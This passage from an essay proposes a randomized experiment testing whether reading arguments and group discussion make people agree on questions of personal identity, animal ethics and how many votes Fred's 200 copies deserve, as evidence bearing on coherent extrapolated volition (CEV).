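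A better test would randomly assign how much people learn. Researchers could recruit a few thousand members of the public and ask them about the teletransporter and eating animals, which divide philosophers equally, and about how many votes Fred's 200 copies should have. If the public were less evenly split on one of these questions, the researchers could replace it with one that divided people as evenly as the others. A third of the participants would do nothing further, a third would read the best arguments on each side, and a third would read them and then discuss them in small groups over several weeks. Everyone would answer again at the end and once more a year later.

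If the arguments moved a question from a 50–50 split to 80–20, the chance that two people disagreed about it would fall from 50 per cent to 32 per cent. Researchers could compare that drop for identity, counting and morality. They would also have to keep the discussion groups separate, like the worlds in Macy's experiments. If every group reached the same answer about Fred's copies, that would be encouraging for CEV. If half the groups agreed on one vote and the other half on 201, the discussion would have produced agreement within each group without settling the question.
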